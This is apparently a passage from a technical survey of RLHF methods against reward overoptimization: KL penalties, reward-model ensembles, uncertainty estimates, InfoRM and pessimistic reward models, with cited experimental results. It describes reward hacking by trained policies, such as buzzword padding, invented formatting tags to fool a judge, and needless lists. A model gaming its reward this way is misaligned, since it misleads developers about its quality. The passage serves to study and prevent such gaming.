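The gradient penalty did best in every row, though all the models are small by current standards. The rows for the reward model also give some reason to doubt that the KL penalty merely acts as early stopping. All of those runs were stopped early, at a point chosen by the measured win rate, and the KL penalty still added between 4 and 9 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several strengths of each penalty, while runs without a penalty had no strength to tune. But a gain of that size in all three models suggests that Gao and colleagues' finding depends on the training setup, as they had warned.

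### Where developers have dropped the KL penalty

In the same table, the KL penalty helped with the learned reward model and the judge but not with fixed rules. Some developers of large models have made a similar distinction. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made rule-based rewards popular in early 2025, still used a KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two papers from later that year that argue for dropping it because it is needlessly conservative for learning long chains of reasoning. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of openly released models, then left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards. The team behind Kimi, another such family, kept it to stabilize training.

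Smaller tests suggest that the penalty matters little with such rewards. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing it from the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model made relatively little difference to mathematical reasoning under three reward designs, one of which added a signal not checked by any rule.

This pattern fits the purpose of the penalty. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is just as reliable on a strange solution as on a familiar one. It does not extrapolate from limited data, so penalizing unfamiliar answers prevents little error and still slows learning. A learned reward model or a judge has to extrapolate where its training data are thin. In the mathematics test with a judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% after training without a constraint. One of the smaller models had learned to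 raise its judge's scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags.

The penalty can also help with problems unrelated to errors in the reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rewarding a model for shorter reasoning. If the policy changes too fast, it learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. A KL penalty towards a regularly updated reference policy prevents sudden large changes while still allowing the policy to change a lot in total.

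The KL penalty also helps preserve variety. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every policy that is always correct earns the same reward, including one that gives the same solution every time. The KL-penalized solution multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends thinking of the penalty as defining a target distribution for the policy to match. Xiong and colleagues make a related point about learned rewards, that a model that only maximized a safety score would refuse to answer anything.

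Training on rule-based rewards can still go wrong. Developers often add points for using the right format, and in Ackermann and colleagues' tests the unconstrained model favored those easy points over correct answers. A reward for correctness alone had a similar effect on competition mathematics. Between training steps 250 and 1,000, the unconstrained model kept improving on the easiest group of problems, but its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2% over the same period.

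## Conservatism in the reward model: ensembles, distributions and robust training

Unlike the KL penalty, a cautious reward model could lower scores only where little evidence supports them. The standard design can't do this because it outputs only one number per response. A score of 2 could be based on thousands of comparisons of similar responses or on none.

The predicted preferences describe how raters would split if the rewards were exactly right, so they don't show how uncertain the rewards are. If two bizarre responses have scores 5 points apart, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one 99% of the time, even if both scores are pure extrapolation.

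### Reward models that include their uncertainty

The most common remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and use the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. The models should agree where the data determine the reward and differ where they extrapolate. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so the members often share one language model and differ only in a small output layer or in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

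The members of an ensemble also need a common zero point. Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, one model may score every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others. This would look like strong disagreement, and the lowest score would always come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

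A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights start with a normal prior of precision λ, and the comparisons narrow it. The standard deviation of a response's reward is then approximately

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z₊ − z₋)(z₊ − z₋)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons, p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, and z₊ and z₋ belong to the preferred and rejected responses. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty about the features in which its two responses differ. Suppose λ is 1, and 100 comparisons each pair a list with a plain paragraph that is otherwise equal. If raters choose the list 60% of the time, the entry of H for lists is 1 + 100 × 0.24 = 25, so the reward for using a list has a standard deviation of 0.2. If no comparison involves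 rhyme, the reward for rhyming keeps its prior standard deviation of 1. The method can detect that a feature has little data, but only if z represents that feature.

Quantile models instead measure the spread of the ratings that a response would get. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict several quantiles of that rating. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is τ per point when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ per point when it is too high. The expected loss is lowest at the τ quantile, which is also why the bakery's costs of 3 and 1 led it to the 75th percentile. They use the median as the reward and the width of an interval between two quantiles as the uncertainty.

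Such an interval mostly reflects noise in the ratings. If half of 1,000 raters give a poem 2 and the other half give it 8, the standard error of the average is only about 0.1, but the interval still runs from 2 to 8. For a response unlike any in the data, the quantiles are extrapolations just as the median is, and nothing ensures that they will be far apart.

Pan and colleagues adjust the interval on held-out ratings so that it contains the true rating with a chosen probability. As with the conformal sets described earlier, this guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. Training breaks this condition by changing which responses the policy gives. The stronger guarantee for each individual response also assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true ones, which is uncertain for unfamiliar responses.

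Pan and colleagues use the interval to change how much each response counts in training. They start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. In their illustration, a response padded with buzzwords and bold type scores 20 and raises its group's average to 9. A concise, helpful response that scores 8 then counts as below average, and training makes it less likely. Giving less weight to responses with wide intervals weakens this effect. The padded response can still become more likely, but more slowly, so the correction is closer to shrinkage than to a lower bound. They report less reward hacking than with ordinary GRPO on three preference datasets.

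### Turning an ensemble into one score

Training usually needs a single reward for each response. Hahami and colleagues, in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, discuss three rules from Coste and colleagues for combining an ensemble's scores. The first uses the mean. The second, worst-case optimization, uses the minimum. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, uses the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is now a number that the developers tune.

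Hahami and colleagues relate all three to the multiplier rule from the section on decisions. The payoff is now a response's uncertain reward r, and β is the weight on the penalty that the imaginary adversary pays for distorting the distribution p of that reward. The response is therefore worth

r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

which they call the effective reward.

If β is large compared with the spread of the scores, exp(−r/β) is approximately 1 − r/β + r²/(2β²). The logarithm of its average is then about −μ/β + σ²/(2β²), where μ is the mean and σ² the variance, and multiplying by −β gives

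r̃ ≈ μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). It is exact if p is normal, and it approaches the mean as β grows. For small β, let m be the lowest of K scores and take it out of the average:

r̃ = m − β · log( average of exp(−(Rᵢ − m)/β) ).

The average is at most 1 and at least 1/K, because the lowest-scoring model contributes 1/K by itself. The effective reward is therefore between m and m + β · log K, and it approaches the minimum as β shrinks.

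Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 5 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 4, the minimum is 0, and the sample variance is 4.44.

| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −18.2 |

If all ten models score a plainer response at 2, the disputed response has the higher mean, but the plainer one has the higher effective reward whenever β is below about 1.3. At β = 0.5, the variance rule gives the disputed response a negative score, lower than any of the ten models gave it. No reweighting of the ten scores could produce a negative average, so the adversary's argument can't justify that score.

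The variance rule also penalizes a few unusually low scores and a few unusually high ones equally. If eight models score a response 0 and two score it 5, the variance is still 4.44. At β = 1, the rule subtracts 2.22 from the mean of 1, which again takes the score below zero. The effective reward, by contrast, is 0.22, only 0.78 below the mean, because the mean is already close to the lowest scores.

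As with lower confidence bounds, a developer who trusts the distribution and cares only about the average has no reason to lower the score. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that raises it, β · log E[exp(r/β)], by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the possible rewards. With eight scores of 5 and two of 0, the formula gives 4.78 at β = 1, above the mean of 4. The caution in r̃ comes entirely from the adversary, so it makes sense only for a developer who suspects that the ensemble's distribution is too favourable.

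### One β or two

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the β of the KL penalty on the policy, so there is no extra parameter to tune. They concede that the two have distinct roles and need not be equal. The policy's β determines how far the policy may move from the reference, and the adversary's β determines how far the true rewards may depart from the ensemble's distribution.

When a single β controls both the KL penalty and the adversary, lowering it relaxes the penalty and strengthens the adversary. Suppose one response has a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the alternative has a known reward of 0. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the uncertain response by exp(1/β − 1/(2β²)). That factor is 1.65 at β = 1, 1 at β = 0.5, and 0.02 at β = 0.25. If the policy used the mean reward instead, the factor would rise from 2.7 to 55 over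 the same range.

More caution may be sensible when the policy has more freedom, since it can then reach more of the overrated responses. But lowering β doesn't change the evidence behind any score, and the derivation doesn't show that the two kinds of caution should change at this particular rate. The shared β has one advantage over a fixed λ. Doubling every reward and β leaves the policy unchanged, as it should. With a fixed λ, the variance penalty would quadruple while the rewards only doubled. Hahami and colleagues suggest the more general cβ for the adversary, which keeps this advantage but leaves c to be determined.

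The choice matters most at small β. At β = 0.05, within the range of the experiments described earlier, λ is 10, so a standard deviation of 1 lowers the score by 10 points. If the ensemble's spread is twice what it should be, the penalty is four times too large. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71% even if the scores are normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default, because the further terms of the expansion are even harder to estimate from so few models. They also note that a freely tuned λ may have been compensating for badly calibrated ensembles, and that fixing it by formula would then remove that correction.

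### Checking the calibration

A reward model's predictions are calibrated if raters prefer a response 70% of the time when the model predicts a 70% preference for it. Its uncertainty should also be calibrated, meaning that the actual frequency stays within the predicted bounds. In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) tested this for ensembles of output layers, ensembles of adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single model to produce varied scores. They used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated the results on a separate benchmark.

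The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of output layers on one training set. The choice of starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. Methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model than when it was general-purpose. Yang and colleagues conclude that most earlier work could have benefited from starting with a reward model. Where they examined calibration in detail, the predicted preferences were off by less than 10 percentage points on average and the bounds by less than 1.

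The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts only violations of the bounds, and a reward model with bounds of 0 and 100% for every comparison would have no error. Yang and colleagues therefore also use a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results cover only responses that no policy had optimized against these reward models.

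Hahami and colleagues trace part of the calibration problem to the labels. The usual loss treats a rater who is 51% sure the same as one who is 99% sure. They suggest recording the rater's confidence and training on the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and stated probabilities. This should help with noise in labels near 50% confidence, but it can't show how the reward model will behave on responses outside the data.

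### Agreement without accuracy

The clearest evidence on such responses comes from experiments at Google by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, differing only in random seed, and then fine-tuned each as a reward model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. For summarization, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

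The reward models differed much more when choosing the best of many responses. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest models from different pretraining seeds picked the same one 40% of the time, and two that shared a pretraining seed did 57% of the time. Models with the same pretraining also overrated each other's choices. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates the uncertainty.

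The next table gives the percentage of cases in which a larger reward model preferred the best of 64 summaries to a summary from the starting policy. Every ensemble had five members.

| Parameters | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean − standard deviation | Pretraining seeds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
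| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |

Varying the pretraining seed helped at every size. The cautious rules beat the mean only for the smallest models, and by at most one point, so most of the benefit came from averaging away the errors of individual models. That makes the estimate more accurate without making it pessimistic. (Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation rather than the variance.)

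Reinforcement learning put more optimization pressure on the ensembles. The effect was clearest with the smallest reward models for a chat assistant, where a larger reward model scored the trained policies. As the weight on the KL penalty fell from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025, the average score of a policy trained on a single reward model fell from 1.43 to 1.03 to −0.35. For a policy trained on the mean of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, the average went from 1.51 to 1.75 to 1.22. The ensemble delayed and reduced overoptimization but didn't prevent it. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, and a separate language model used as a judge found more reward hacking than the larger model's scores showed.

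In the cases the ensembles missed, all the members made the same mistake. The chat policy learned to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons, but roughly 50% of the policy's answers when it was trained with the ensemble or with any of three of its five members. Summarization policies trained for quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the original. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with few details contains few errors.

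Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate the same way. The dose example is an extreme case, since the straight lines in an ensemble would all lead to the same wrong dose.

The spread is still informative. During training on summaries, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's outputs, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement is evidence of error, since the models can't all be right, but agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy because they may share a mistake.

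### Restricting what the reward model can use

An alternative is to train the reward model to rely on fewer features, so that it has fewer misleading ones to extrapolate from. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with an information bottleneck. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers, adds random noise to them, and computes the reward from the result. Training maximizes the usual log-probability of the raters' choices minus a penalty for how far the distribution of the noisy numbers is from a standard normal. Preserving more detail about the response increases the penalty, so a detail is worth keeping only if it improves the prediction of preferences enough to outweigh the penalty.

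InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on familiar test data and more accurate on unfamiliar data. On one unfamiliar benchmark, it scored 68.7% versus the standard model's 64.9% with Llama 2, and 78.5% versus 77.3% with Qwen2.5. Policies trained on InfoRM also gave shorter answers, which suggests that InfoRM relied less on length.

Miao and colleagues then found that responses showing signs of reward hacking, according to GPT-4, were outliers in the compressed space. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average response of the starting policy, scaled by how much those responses vary in each direction. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal space were not a reliable sign of reward hacking. In InfoRM's space they were reliable enough to use as a warning to stop training, or as a penalty on the reward:

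r(x) − γ · √( (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m) ).

Here h is the compressed response, m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's compressed responses, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Like the penalty on unsupported tokens, this penalty could be included in the reported score.

The next table compares these policies with ones trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty. Each entry gives the percentages of wins and losses according to GPT-4, and the rest are ties.

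| Starting model | Helpfulness: InfoRM | Helpfulness: InfoRM with distance penalty | Harmlessness: InfoRM | Harmlessness: InfoRM with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4–9.9 | 66.3–9.6 | 34.9–28.4 | 42.8–16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5–9.1 | 76.1–8.8 | 37.6–32.9 | 45.2–20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1–14.7 | 64.8–11.3 | 29.7–37.8 | 33.9–27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1–12.1 | 71.2–6.9 | 25.1–27.3 | 42.1–18.8 |

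InfoRM alone was clearly better on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it lost more often than it won with two of the four models. Adding the distance penalty reversed both of those results. InfoRM also beat ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or the variance rule. However, GPT-4 both judged the answers and identified the reward hacking, so these tests can't detect exploits that GPT-4 rates highly.

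Miao and colleagues claim that the distance penalty is equivalent to pessimism. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ · h and that the true weights lie within a certain Σ-weighted distance of the estimated weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest possible reward for a response is its estimated reward minus a multiple of √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h). Measuring h from the starting policy's average gives the penalty above.

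The equivalence is looser than claimed. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, but InfoRM computes it with a small neural network. The proof also assumes that the compared answers come from the starting policy. In the experiments, they came from Anthropic's published datasets, while the starting policies were other companies' models fine-tuned on different conversations. In the proof, the penalty shrinks as comparisons accumulate, whereas in practice the developers set γ.

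The proof also treats the worst case for the whole policy as the average of the worst cases for each response, but the two can differ. Suppose one candidate reward function scores two responses 5 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 5. A policy that produces each response half the time earns 2.5 under either function, but the worst case for each response is 0, so the average of the worst cases is also 0. Taking the minimum of an ensemble has the same effect, so both methods leave out the protection a policy gets from varying its responses.

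### Errors that come from the raters

All these methods estimate how well the reward model has learned what the raters prefer, but none of them can detect that the raters are wrong. In the earlier example with lists, suppose that lists are no better than paragraphs, and raters choose them 60% of the time only because they look thorough. With 100 comparisons, the Bayesian last layer estimates the reward for a list at about 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A developer who subtracts two standard deviations gets a score of about 0, which happens to be correct. With 10,000 comparisons, the estimate is 0.41, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the cautious score is 0.36. The additional data have reduced the penalty by about 90%, but the estimate is still about 0.4 too high.

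An ensemble has the same weakness, because every member learns from the same labels. A quantile model may have a wide interval if raters often disagree about lists, but the width doesn't indicate which raters are right. An information bottleneck can drop a misleading feature that predicts the labels only weakly, which may be why InfoRM led to shorter answers. If the feature predicts the labels well, training will tend to keep it, because the objective defines relevance by those labels.

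Finding such an error requires judgements made another way, for example by raters who have more time or can check the facts. If those judgements show that lists are no better, the right correction is to lower the estimated reward for lists, however low the reward model's estimated uncertainty was.

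## Does a cautious reward model make the KL penalty unnecessary?

A developer who makes the reward model cautious still has to set β, and the best setting depends on how much of the overestimation the caution removes. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a plain, a detailed and an unusual response with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the first two scores are right, but the unusual response is really worth 0. The table gives the true average reward after training for three amounts of caution about the unusual response.

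| Score of the unusual response | No penalty | KL penalty with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no caution) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 (half the error removed) | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0 (the whole error removed) | 1 | 0.64 |

The reference policy earns 0.40. If caution removes half the error, the unusual response still has the highest score, so a policy trained without the penalty ends up always giving that response, and adding the penalty helps a great deal. If caution removes the whole error, the penalty's only effect is to stop the policy from always giving the detailed response.

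Developers don't know how much error remains in a real reward model, so they have to test whether the penalty still helps. Two experiments included runs with each safeguard alone, with both and with neither.

### A small penalty on top of an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted Gao and colleagues' design to openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained five 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on its judgements, each with a different random seed. In one version of the data they reversed 25% of the judgements, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps, either on a single proxy or on the ensemble, whose scores they combined by the mean, the minimum or the variance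 rule. They repeated this with a range of KL weights.

Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule gave better final policies than a single proxy or the mean, but they only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

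For a single proxy, the final gold reward was highest at a penalty weight of 0.01, not 0.2, even though the policy overoptimized at 0.01. A strong penalty can prevent a decline in gold reward by keeping the policy from improving much, so a policy that doesn't overoptimize isn't necessarily good.

Disagreement within the ensemble gives some idea of how much the two safeguards overlap. With the noisy labels, training on the mean raised the variance of the five scores about 2.5-fold. The variance rule held the increase to about 20%, and adding the small KL penalty lowered the final variance only slightly. Yet the penalty eliminated the remaining overoptimization. That overoptimization may have come from answers that all five proxies overrated, which the variance rule can't detect.

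When training also included a KL penalty, policies trained with the variance rule beat policies trained on single proxies in about 63% of comparisons with noisy labels and 60% with clean ones, according to the gold model. Coste and colleagues extended some runs to 10,000 steps, found that the ensembles remained stable, and concluded that they remove the need for early stopping. But those runs kept the KL weight of 0.01, so they don't show that an ensemble would have been stable for that long without the penalty.

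The same caution applies to their results for best-of-n sampling. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization with n up to 12,500 and no KL penalty. But best-of-n sampling itself limits the KL divergence from the starting policy to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 8.4 for n = 12,500.

Some errors remained even with both the variance rule and the small KL penalty. When prompted for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with both safeguards was less repetitive, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

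### Training the reward model against its own optimizer

An ensemble lowers a score only where its members disagree. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead look for the answers that an optimizer would choose and lower their scores as far as the comparisons allow. They start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to solve

min over r of { max over π of ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ) + α · L(r) }.

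Here E_π[r] is the average reward of the policy's answers, E_ref[r] is the average reward of the reference policy's answers, and L(r) is the usual loss on the raters' comparisons. The policy is trained to maximize its lead over the reference policy. The reward model is trained to reduce that lead, but L(r) penalizes it for departing from the raters' comparisons. A larger α means less pessimism. The formula must include E_ref[r] because rewards have no natural zero. Without it, the reward model could lower every score by the same amount without increasing L(r).

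Such problems are normally hard to solve because every change to the reward model requires training a new policy. Xu and colleagues avoid this by considering only best-of-n policies, which all draw n answers from one fixed model and differ only in which answer they keep. Among these policies, the one that keeps the answer with the highest r earns the highest average reward under r. The best policy for any reward model is therefore available without training, and only the minimization remains.

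Each fine-tuning step draws 64 answers to a prompt and finds the one with the highest score. It then lowers that score relative to the score of an answer from the reference policy, while also fitting a batch of comparisons. The gradient calculation can treat the selected answer as fixed, because a tiny change in the reward model alters the selection only when two answers are tied, and switching between tied answers doesn't change the maximum.

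A small case shows how the pessimism depends on the evidence. Suppose best-of-n sampling always finds answer A, the reference policy always gives answer B, and raters preferred A in k of m comparisons. If d is A's lead over B, the reward model minimizes

d + α · [ −k · log σ(d) − (m − k) · log σ(−d) ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(d) = k/m − 1/(αm).

With α = 1, the predicted preference for A falls from 70% to 60% if A wins 7 of 10 comparisons, but only to 69% if it wins 70 of 100. If A wins 3 of 4, the prediction falls from 75% to 50%, which removes A's lead. For large m, the reduction in d is close to the variance of the estimated lead divided by α. The method therefore acts much like the variance rule but needs only one reward model.

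This caution belongs to the estimation stage by the earlier test, because it changes the reward model's scores. Xu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model fitted the comparisons about as well as the original, so the comparisons were evidently also consistent with lower scores for the answers the optimizer favoured.

They also prove a bound on regret. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, all rewards lie between −R and R, and the family of reward models contains the true reward. With a suitable α, the regret relative to any other best-of-n policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

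(√6/4) · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √( log(M/δ) / N ),

where N is the number of comparisons and M measures the size of the family. The coefficient C is large if some member of the family can be nearly right about the compared answers but badly wrong about the other policy. As with χPO, the guarantee is only as good as the data's coverage of a good policy. Liu, Lu and colleagues had derived their imitation loss from a similar contest between a policy and a reward function, but with a KL penalty on the policy. Xu and colleagues leave the penalty out and get a tighter bound, which they take as a sign that it adds unnecessary pessimism.

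If the true reward is in the family, the minimization could have chosen it, which limits how far the chosen reward model can overrate its own policy. Without this assumption, as in the dose example with its straight lines, there is no such limit.

The bound is also very loose. Even with perfect coverage, R = 5 and 95% confidence, it takes more than 5 million comparisons to bring the bound below 10, the largest possible regret. The bound also applies only to best-of-n policies, which with n = 64 can multiply an answer's probability by at most 64. Reinforcement learning can increase it by much more, so only an experiment can show whether the pessimism carries over.

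### Results with and without the penalty

The main experiment used models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Qwen2.5, a language model with 32 billion parameters, compared each summary with one written by a person and judged the starting model's summaries better 25.6% of the time. The table gives the corresponding percentages after reinforcement learning, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

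| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 (9.2) | 7.2 (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 (11.6) | 40.8 (114.0) |

Training with neither safeguard made the summaries far worse than before. Either safeguard alone prevented this, with almost equal averages over two runs of 40.5% for the KL penalty and 41.4% for the pessimistic reward. However, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward moved more than ten times as far from the reference policy. A large distance is therefore not harmful in itself, and a developer who monitored only the KL divergence would have rejected a good policy.

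Using both safeguards together seems to have hurt performance by applying caution twice, which is how Xu and colleagues interpret the result, but there are reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The policy with both safeguards moved slightly further from the reference policy than the one with the penalty alone, so the extra caution didn't hold it closer. Best-of-64 sampling with a pessimistic reward reached 39.2%, although its KL divergence from the model it samples from can't exceed 3.2. A penalty that allowed a KL divergence of 11.6 should have left room to do at least as well.

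Chance may account for part of the shortfall. When Xu and colleagues varied n from 16 to 128, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward scored between 36.6% and 39.2% with no clear trend, so differences of two or three points may mean little. They reported repeat runs for the two policies that used only one safeguard, but not for the policy that used both. That policy's 36.0% is still well above the starting model's 25.6%, so combining the safeguards reduced performance moderately at most.

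The pessimistic reward had a clearer advantage in direct comparisons. Averaged over two runs, the judge preferred summaries from the policy trained on it to those from KL-penalized training 57.2% of the time. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the two policies' results against human summaries would imply only about 51%. The judge's preferences therefore don't fit on a single scale, and the ranking depends on the opponent. DPO, for example, averaged only 37.5% against the human summaries, but the pessimistic policy beat it just 51.2% of the time. The pessimistic policy also won 55.0% of comparisons with χPO and 62.0% with the imitation method.

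In another task, the models had to continue a film review in a positive tone. The same language model supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, so rater errors could not make the two disagree. In one run, training on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for KL-penalized training on the ordinary reward and 95.0 for DPO. But the averages over two runs were 96.1, 92.0 and 95.0, so the other pessimistic run scored only about 93.9, below DPO.

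The starting model had scored 89.6 on this task, so KL-penalized training gained only about 2 points. The published settings list a single KL weight of 0.05, which may have been too strong for film reviews. The score also measures only positive sentiment. A policy that wrote the same enthusiastic sentence every time would do very well, and any variety the KL penalty preserved would not raise the score.

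### Why the two experiments disagree

Coste and colleagues got the best results from a little of both safeguards, while Xu and colleagues did better with either one alone. The most likely reason is that their cautious reward models removed different amounts of error. The five proxies in Coste and colleagues' ensemble shared the same pretraining and data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models tend to overrate the same answers. A KL penalty can still guard against those shared errors, as in the middle row of the first table in this section. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their reward model against an optimizer, which can lower a score even when every member of an ensemble would agree on it. This may bring the reward model closer to the table's bottom row.

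The KL weights may also matter. Xu and colleagues reported only one weight for the pessimistic reward, 0.05. The weight that worked best with the ensembles was 0.01, and it might have given Xu and colleagues a better result than either of their good ones. This comparison is rough, because the effect of a KL weight depends on the scale of the rewards, and reversing 25% of the labels changes that scale. If the better of two answers wins only 75% of the comparisons, its reward is only 1.1 higher than the other's, however much better it is.

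Label noise doesn't seem to explain the disagreement by itself, since 0.01 was also the best weight for every ensemble rule when the labels were clean. The size of the reward models is a more plausible factor. Coste and colleagues' main proxies were about thirty times smaller than the policy, whereas Xu and colleagues used models of the same size for both, and a small proxy is likely to leave more errors for the policy to exploit. (Ensembles still helped when Coste and colleagues used proxies with 1.3 billion parameters.)

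The experiments also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold reward throughout training, so they could see small declines. Xu and colleagues reported win rates only for finished policies, which can't show whether quality had peaked earlier. If it had, a small KL penalty might have helped there too. Their summaries were also scored by a different judge from the human raters who supplied the training comparisons. Some of the traits that lowered the scores may have been ones those raters had rewarded, and neither a cautious reward model nor a KL penalty corrects that mismatch.

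Both experiments kept the KL weight fixed during each run, which is probably not the most effective form of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested a schedule that sets the weight in round i to β/i. In their summarization task, it did notably better than a fixed weight, and reference resets did better still. A pessimistic reward that matches a fixed penalty might therefore do worse than a well-scheduled penalty.

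*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes using one β to set both the KL penalty and the reward model's caution. This fits Xu and colleagues' results better than Coste and colleagues'. Lowering β would move a developer from a strong penalty with a nearly ordinary reward to a weak penalty with a very cautious one, so the two safeguards would not both be strong or both be weak. But at β = 0.01, the formula subtracts 50 times the ensemble's variance, whereas Coste and colleagues subtracted 0.5 times the variance in their main comparison.

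### Later tests of ensembles

Later experiments were less favourable to ensembles. In the tests described earlier, Dai and colleagues used four-member ensembles with either the minimum or the variance rule, and most of those runs still overoptimized. They attribute this to unfamiliar answers, which become more common as training continues. Their findings weaken Coste and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles make early stopping unnecessary.

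Wang and colleagues compared several methods, all without a KL penalty, using a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and averaging over five runs. With PPO on a single reward model, the gold reward peaked at 1.20 above its starting value. With an ensemble, it peaked at 0.94 for the mean and 1.00 for the variance rule. Caution can't be the reason for the lower peaks, because taking the mean adds no caution and gave the lowest peak. The ensembles didn't make the proxy reward more accurate either. At the peak, it overestimated the improvement by 1.67 with the variance rule and by 1.15 with the single model.

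Comparing policies at their peak quality favours methods without safeguards, because a developer gets that quality only by stopping training at exactly the right moment. A cautious reward model should be most useful when the developer can't identify that moment. So although Wang and colleagues' results show that an ensemble can lower the best quality a policy reaches, they don't show that an ensemble is useless without a KL penalty.

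Their own method also omits the penalty, but it still uses the KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved during training. The method allows for larger errors in the reward as that distance grows, but does not directly penalize the policy for moving.

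## Guarding against worst-case value or worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues also use a different criterion from DRO, which ranks choices by their lowest value over the ambiguity set. They measure each choice's regret against the best choice under the same possible truth, and pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

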